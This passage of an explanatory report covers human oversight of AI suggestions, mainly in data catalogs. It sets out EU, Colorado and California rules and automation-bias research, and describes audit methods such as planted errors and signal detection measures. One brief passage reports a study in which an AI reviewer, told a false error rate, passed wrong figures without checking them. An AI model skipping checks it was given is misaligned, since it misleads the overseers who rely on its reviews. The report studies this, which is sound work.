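Article 26 gives the deployer, the company that uses the system, its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system and keep its logs. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains. These articles place the duties on the two companies, not on the employee who approves a suggestion.

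The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because being aware of the bias doesn't remove it. In Skitka's simulated flights, teaching crews about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to override the system, but doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes she must catch.

It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people may start from the match the system proposed, so their reviews aren't fully independent.

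Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include Articles 10, 14 and 26.

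### Data governance for training data

Article 10 is the part of the AI Act closest to a data steward's everyday work. It applies to the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. They have to manage this data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which includes attending to:

- where the data came from and, if it is personal, why someone originally collected it
- how people or software labelled, cleaned and combined it
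- what the data is supposed to measure
- gaps in the data, and biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. To look for bias, a provider may need sensitive data such as people's ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

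A good data catalog already holds much of this information, so a provider could use it to show compliance. But Article 10 doesn't require a person to approve each label or description. A provider could let software label the data and then check a sample against independent answers, which might give better evidence of quality than quick approvals of every label.

### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that an output does this if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The law can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

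It is hard to prove afterwards whether a score affected what someone decided. In rules he adopted on 19 November 2026, Colorado's attorney general dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on the company. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Colorado presumes material influence if the software produces an output such as "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

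- independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information" other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- had expertise in the subject

Evidence that the company made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

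An earlier draft, from October, tied the presumption to whether the output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. He is right that agreement alone is weak evidence of influence, which is why the farm trial in the previous section needed coin flips.

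But the employer knows what the manager read and how long she had, and an applicant has no practical way to find out. That is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. The EDPS recommends a similar presumption for EU institutions whose staff rely heavily on a system.

The rebuttal evidence describes how the manager worked but doesn't show how the score affected her judgment. The pathologists examined each tissue image themselves and still moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's. An employer would have better evidence if managers recorded their own assessments before seeing the scores.

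If the law covers the tool, a rejected applicant gets an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The company then has 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. This prevents a second AI suggestion from influencing the reviewer, but knowing the original outcome could still bias her toward it.

Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

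California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, give companies a much stronger reason to involve a person. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

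The table applies these laws to the retailer's instalment plan, assuming that each one covers the company.

| | Employee clicks "confirm" without looking further | Employee studies the application and can overrule the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably a human decision, unless she still draws strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |
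| California | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered, but the retailer can rebut this |

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input.

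His argument starts from research on how people use algorithmic advice, which suggests that they can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. A policy that depends on them therefore gives false reassurance, and an agency can use it to justify an algorithm that it should have fixed or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error.

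Green would require the agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to give empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first step of Green's argument, but "can't" is too strong if it means that review is useless. The checkers of the 1974 death certificates found 69% of the coders' errors. Green's argument needs review to be far too weak to make a bad system safe, which can be true even if review improves a fairly good one.

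Green's burden of proof could also protect bad human decisions, because an agency that has to justify an algorithm but not its existing procedure may keep a procedure that treats people worse. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that human decision-making isn't always better or more transparent. Green's test would be fairer if the agency had to compare the algorithm, with its proposed oversight, against what staff do now.

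### Accountability and the right to contest

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person can play in an automated process, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, and treating the people it affects with dignity. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role the person is meant to play and then give her what she needs for it. On this view, evidence that people miss errors counts heavily against some uses of human review and much less against others.

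The accountability argument is the less convincing reply to Green. An employee who approves 400 refusals a day can take the blame for a wrong one but has little chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the impact of a failure she barely controlled.

The right to contest a decision is easier to defend. Someone who handles an appeal gets a case that somebody has objected to, often with a reason and new facts, so she doesn't have to stay alert through hundreds of correct cases. If an applicant writes that the late payments on her file belong to another person with the same name, the reviewer knows what to check.

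For this to work, the applicant must know what to object to. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Thornhill also proposes recording what human reviewers considered, similar to the decision records that Akhtar and Freeman suggest for data catalogs.

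Appeals correct only the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. Many applicants will accept a wrong refusal, and someone who never saw a job advertisement because an algorithm filtered it out has nothing to appeal. An agency could accept Green's argument and still offer appeals, as long as it didn't treat them as evidence that the system makes few mistakes.

### Where catalog tags come in

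Most tags in a data catalog fall outside these rules. Labelling cust_ref as personal data isn't a decision about any particular customer, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include catalog software as such, and the Act exempts many systems in the listed areas that perform only a narrow procedural task. The examples in its preamble include sorting documents into categories and turning unstructured data into structured data. Colorado's law excludes narrow data processing that makes no inference about a consumer. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it also excludes tools that only summarise or present information for human review, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking or prediction that influences the outcome.

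The answer changes if the software labels people instead of columns. A tag such as "likely to default" on a customer's record is a prediction about her. If the retailer refuses her credit because of it, the tag plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score.

An ordinary column tag can also affect people indirectly. Suppose the retailer's orders table has a column called "late_flag". The AI describes it as "customer paid late", and a steward accepts the description, but the column records late deliveries. A year later, a data scientist finds the column in the catalog and uses it to train the credit-scoring system. The system then gives lower scores to customers whose parcels arrived late.

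Once the AI Act's duties apply, Article 10 would require the provider to examine what the column is supposed to measure, and a careful provider might find the mistake. Article 22 of the GDPR and the Colorado rules apply much later, when the retailer refuses somebody credit. The employee who handles that application may study it for ten minutes, with full authority to overrule the score, and see only "three late payments". Her review meets most of the legal conditions for being meaningful, but it relies on what the steward decided the column meant, in a few seconds, a year earlier.

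The retailer is also responsible for some results no matter who approved the tag. If a customer asks the retailer to delete her data and has the right to have it deleted, the GDPR requires the retailer to comply. It must delete the number in the orders table even if a steward wrongly rejected the tag on cust_ref.

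## What the cases share and how to test a review step

The table below compares the cases by who made the suggestion, whether anyone could establish a right answer, and what a reviewer had to do or risk to disagree. A dash means the case was a one-off experiment with no follow-up.

| Case | Who suggested | Right answer? | Measured effect | Cost of disagreeing | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
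| Company data catalogs | AI | Usually, if someone traces the data | No published miss rate | Time to open other tables | Some vendors offer approval of a rule instead of each item |
| Swedish census, industry codes | Clerk | Yes, though skilled coders sometimes differed | Verifiers missed up to 66% of errors | Correcting a colleague | Independent review largely replaced verification |
| US death certificates, 1974 | Clerk | Usually | Verifiers missed 31% of errors | Retyping the record | Independent review, then mostly automatic coding |
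| Simulated flights | Automated aid | Yes | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions | A glance at the gauges | Training reduced this error in a second experiment |
| Tumour-cell estimates | AI | Yes | Experts moved about halfway to the AI's number | Trusting one's own eye | – |
| Heart sounds, last block | AI | Yes | Physicians agreed with 42% of wrong advice | Contradicting an AI described as 96% accurate | – |
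| Chemical names in abstracts | Software | Mostly | Two of three curators went from about 50% to 95% agreement with the software | Removing or redrawing marks | – |
| MEDLINE headings | Software | Partly | No miss rate | Time, for indexers paid by the article | Full automation, with labels and some human review |
| Emissions figures | Researchers posing as an AI | Yes | People missed 18% to 69% of errors, depending on the type | Typing the right value, for some | – |
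| Vaccine themes | Language model | No single one | Overlap with the model rose from 40% to over 80% | Choosing unlisted themes | – |
| Farm analysis | AI agent | No, two defensible options | Flip rate of 72 points | Arguing with the agent | – |

In every case where researchers measured how people responded to suggestions, they let through a substantial share of the wrong ones or moved their own answers a long way towards the machine's. This happened even when checking was easy. The students in the simulated flights only had to glance at a gauge, yet they missed a larger share of errors than the death-certificate verifiers, who had a single task and knew that others would review their work.

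The Swedish and US statistics offices gave up routine approval because independent coding found more errors, while the National Library of Medicine did so because of a backlog.

The rates in the table can't be meaningfully averaged, because a miss rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers fail to catch, while a flip rate applies to decisions with no wrong option. Even a single experiment can give very different miss rates depending on the mix of errors. If four-fifths of the errors in the emissions study had been misspellings and the rest had broken a rule, participants would have missed 28% overall. With the proportions reversed, they would have missed 59%. A company therefore has to test its own reviewers on the mix of errors they encounter in their work.

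### What the acceptance rate hides

Many companies already track how often stewards accept suggestions. If q is the share of suggestions that are wrong, m the miss rate and o the overcorrection rate, then

acceptance rate = (1 − q)(1 − o) + q × m.

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong and stewards reject 1% of the right ones. A careless steward who misses 60% of the errors has an acceptance rate of

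0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.1%.

A careful steward who misses 10% of wrong suggestions has an acceptance rate of 94.6%. The wrong suggestions this steward accepts make up 0.5% of all items, compared with 3.0% for a less careful steward. That is a sixfold difference, but their acceptance rates are only 2.5 points apart.

Other changes can hide a gap that small. If the careless steward started rejecting 3.6% of the right suggestions, her acceptance rate would drop to 94.6%, the same as the careful steward's, though she would still miss 60% of the errors. If the careful steward got a better AI that was wrong only 2.2% of the time, her acceptance rate would rise to about 97%. A manager who sees 97% therefore can't tell whether the steward is careless or the AI is good.

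### An audit with planted errors

A planted error is a wrong suggestion that a company inserts deliberately to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a company takes 60 columns whose meaning its staff have established, suggests a wrong tag for each, and mixes these suggestions into the ordinary queue. The software keeps a list of the planted suggestions so that none can take effect, even if accepted. If stewards catch 36 and accept 24, the miss rate is 40%.

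Sixty is a small sample, so the company also needs a confidence interval. With p = 0.40, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.432 ± 0.128) / 1.064,

or 29% to 53%. The stewards are clearly neither catching nearly everything nor approving everything, but the audit can't say whether they miss a third of errors or half. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors.

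The formula also assumes that the 60 results are unrelated. If six stewards saw ten errors each and one of them was careless, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Ten errors each are too few to rank the stewards, since catching six of ten is consistent with a catch rate from 31% to 83%.

The audit can't measure how often the AI is wrong. If a separate check finds that 5% of its suggestions are wrong, then 6,500 of the 130,000 columns in the earlier example would have wrong suggestions, and stewards would accept roughly 1,900 to 3,400 of them.

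Stewards should also say what is wrong with each tag they reject, because a steward who rejected one in five suggestions at random would still catch about 12 of the 60 planted errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of chip-design code and found a similar gap between flagging faults and explaining them. Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

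Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a planted-error test in which 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

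### Why planted errors can flatter reviewers

Mahmud compared real and planted faults in the same 42 chip designs. Together, the 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while the real ones are in code that another AI generated to look right. Human stewards may also find an artificial mistake easier to spot than a plausible one, though these results come from AI models.

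*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a plausible mistake. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A query on the location column returns 2, but the right answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site codes. A person inventing errors to test a review step is unlikely to think of this one, so a list of real mistakes that got past earlier reviewers is a better source of test errors.

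Planting errors can also make them more common than usual, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. If 1% of a catalog's suggestions are wrong, adding 60 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 raises the share to 6.6%, so stewards would see errors far more often during the test than in their normal work. Spreading the same 60 over 6,000 suggestions would raise the share to only 2%.

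*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones and gave feedback on them, and raised few false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit mostly applied to targets that resembled the extra ones.

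Planting errors can therefore improve the performance it is meant to measure. A one-off audit can then overstate how well reviewers normally perform, but the same effect is a reason to plant errors permanently. That may not be the best remedy, though, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen.

### Sensitivity and willingness to object

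If an audit contains only wrong suggestions, a steward who rejects everything gets the best score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of checking include statements that are surprising but true. A company can do the same by including unusual tags that it knows are right.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, meaning how readily she reports an error. Using the miss rate m and the overcorrection rate o, the two measures are

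sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(1 − m) − Φ⁻¹(o)

bias: c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − m) + Φ⁻¹(o)]

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A higher d′ means she distinguishes better, and a higher c means she is more reluctant to object. The experts in Dong's study had a d′ of about 1.1.

Suppose training makes a steward more suspicious.

| | Before training | After training |
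|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions caught | 60% | 80% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 2% | 7.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Reluctance to object, c | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Wrong items after review, if 5% of suggestions are wrong | 3.9% | 7.8% |

After the training, the reviewer catches a third more errors, but she is no better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, and the catalog ends up with twice as many mistakes. If she were tested only on planted errors, the training would look successful.

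Being more suspicious can still be worthwhile if a missed error is costly enough. In signal detection theory, she should reject a suggestion when the evidence she sees is at least

(1 − q)/q × (cost of rejecting a right suggestion / cost of accepting a wrong one)

times as likely for a wrong suggestion as for a right one. With 5% of suggestions wrong and equal costs, this threshold is 19. If accepting a wrong tag costs 19 times as much, it falls to 1. Someone reviewing a good AI should thus reject fewer suggestions than someone reviewing a poor one, so a high miss rate doesn't always come from laziness. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports the corresponding pattern in studies of visual search, where rarer targets reduce both detections and false alarms.

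Langer and his co-authors extend the approach to unfair outputs and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Likewise, a company must define "personal data" before it can score stewards on how they apply that tag.

### Checking a sample without seeing the suggestions

Blind independent coding measures real errors. Two stewards each tag the same 600 randomly chosen columns from the source, without seeing the AI's tag or the one in the catalog, and a third settles their differences. Comparing the resulting tags with the AI's suggestions shows how many tags were wrong before review, and comparing them with the final catalog shows how many are wrong after it.

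At two minutes per column, this takes each steward 20 hours. If 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the sample would contain about 30 errors. If reviewers had accepted 18 of them, the miss rate would be 60%, with an interval of 42% to 75%, which is wider than in the planted-error audit. A company can use the blind sample to estimate the AI's error rate and planted errors to estimate the miss rate more precisely, then check whether the two methods give very different miss rates. Neither method can establish a right answer where the experts disagree about what the tag means.

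### Withholding or randomising suggestions

The software can also hide the AI's suggestion for a random tenth of columns until the steward has saved her own choice. Comparing the error rate of those first choices with that of ordinary reviewed tags shows whether the suggestions help.

For choices with no right answer, the software could recommend one of two acceptable definitions at random, as in the farm trial. The flip rate then measures how much the recommendation influences people, but not whether that influence is harmful.

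Random assignment makes it possible to estimate an average effect, but not to tell which individual decisions changed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this limit by reanalysing a trial of programmers by the research organisation METR. METR estimated that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet the data from their 246 tasks are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

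### Review times and later reversals

Review times are easy to collect and can expose a review that was too short. A steward who approved the tag on cust_ref in five seconds didn't study the customer table. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been answering email.

A manager can learn more from a log of what the reviewer opened. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts in which 30% contained a wrong figure but told it that only 3% did. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In each of those cases, it had not looked up any line that would have exposed the error. A log would have shown this, but it would not identify everyone who defers to an AI.

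Reversals are accepted tags that somebody later changes. If the changes are correct, the number of reversals is the minimum number of errors that people approved. The true number may be far higher, because people reverse only the errors they notice. If 3% of accepted tags are wrong and users notice and reverse one in twenty of those errors, the reversal rate will be 0.15%. A rise in reversals could mean that approval has become careless or that users have started looking more closely.

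### Looking for items the AI never suggested

Testing the AI's suggestions won't reveal personal columns that it left untagged, although the blind sample will include some if it is drawn from all columns. A company can look for more by sampling the untagged columns. Suppose it checks 500 of 100,000 untagged columns and finds that five are personal. That is 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.3%, so about 430 to 2,300 of the untagged columns need a tag.

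Omissions are hard for AI reviewers too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Omissions are also common in practice. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 real reports, and omission was the most frequent type.

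*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the effect of checking unflagged cases in the US food-benefits programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review.

### When people and AI do better together

The value of an approval step also depends on how well the steward and the AI each perform alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems studied, people made the final decision, as stewards do.

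The results use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

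Two tasks from the same research group illustrate the difference.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which is discouraging for catalogs that rely on a confidence percentage next to each tag. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.19). Suggestions may therefore be more useful for writing descriptions than for accepting or rejecting tags.

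The experiments varied widely, most used artificial tasks, and they predate today's AI models. As AI improves, more tagging work will probably resemble the hotel review task, but tags that depend on unwritten knowledge of the business may still resemble the bird task.

A newer result is more favourable to combining people with AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and models made different mistakes. But the study pooled diagnoses from both rather than having doctors approve a machine's answer, so it supports independent review more than suggest-then-confirm.

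### Choosing a procedure

A company should first ask whether anyone can look up the right answer. When nobody can, as with the definition of "active customer", the data owner should record a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, then read the best case for each option and decide.

For items with a right answer, the tests supply q, m and o, and the company has to estimate three costs in minutes of staff time. Let L be the cost of accepting a wrong item, S the cost of spoiling a right one, and t the time per review. With these added to the inequality from the first section, approval is worthwhile when

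(1 − m) × q × L > o × (1 − q) × S + t.

The example below uses a 40% miss rate, a 2% overcorrection rate and two minutes per review. The costs are assumptions.

| | "Personal data" tag | "created_at" description |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a wrong one, L | 600 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cost of spoiling a right one, S | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Approval is worthwhile if the AI's error rate is above | 0.7% | 35% |
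| Error-free checks needed before dropping approval | About 415 | 7 |

The last row follows a rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a small threshold, a company needs to find no errors in about N independent checks, where N is 3 divided by the threshold. The checks have to cover the same kind of item, since 415 correct tags on email columns are weak evidence that generic customer numbers are tagged correctly.

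The company can then choose among three procedures:

- **Keep item-by-item approval** when the inequality holds and the reviewed tags are more accurate than the AI's alone. This is most likely when stewards know things that the AI doesn't and have time to look up the rest.
- **Use independent review** when a wrong item is costly and stewards miss too many errors after seeing the suggestion.
- **Automate with sampled audits** when errors are cheap or review makes the result worse. The catalog should label these items as unreviewed, and the auditors must not see the tags, because a checker who misses half the errors can easily pass a bad batch.

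Independent review won't remove every error either. Suppose the AI gets 5% of yes-or-no tags wrong, a steward working alone gets 8% wrong, and both are wrong on the same 1%. They disagree on 11% of columns. If a third person settles nine in ten of those correctly, 2.1% of tags end up wrong. Approval with the rates above would leave 3.9% wrong. The gain may justify the extra work for columns that hold personal data, but probably not for a column like "created_at".

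One catalog can use all three procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends combining kinds of oversight according to the stakes, with a person deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable groups. A company should repeat the tests when it changes its AI model, because the new model will make different mistakes.

### Cost and honesty towards staff

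Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that testing oversight by experiment takes expertise and money, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Checklists are cheaper but can pass oversight that doesn't work. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But a team that approves everything in five seconds can still clearly pass a checklist on training and authority, so a company that runs experiments only after unclear results may never run one.

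For a large catalog, the test takes little time compared with a full review. Two stewards would spend 40 hours on the blind sample, and preparing 60 planted errors at ten minutes each would take another ten hours. The total of 50 hours is just over 1% of the 4,333 hours needed to review all 130,000 columns at two minutes each. A company with only 500 columns could skip the statistics and check every column independently.

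Airports show that errors can be planted openly, even if the practice may seem like a trap for staff. Many countries require software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and screeners get feedback on how they did. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But they rated 34% of a sample of these images as unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. Asking stewards whether the planted tags look believable would reveal the same weakness in a catalog.

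A company can tell its stewards that it plants errors without saying which ones, and reveal each planted error as soon as the steward has decided. Knowing this may make stewards more careful, but if the planting continues, that extra care becomes part of the normal process. Managers should use the results to judge the process before the people working in it, because a steward with five seconds per column will miss errors however conscientious she is.
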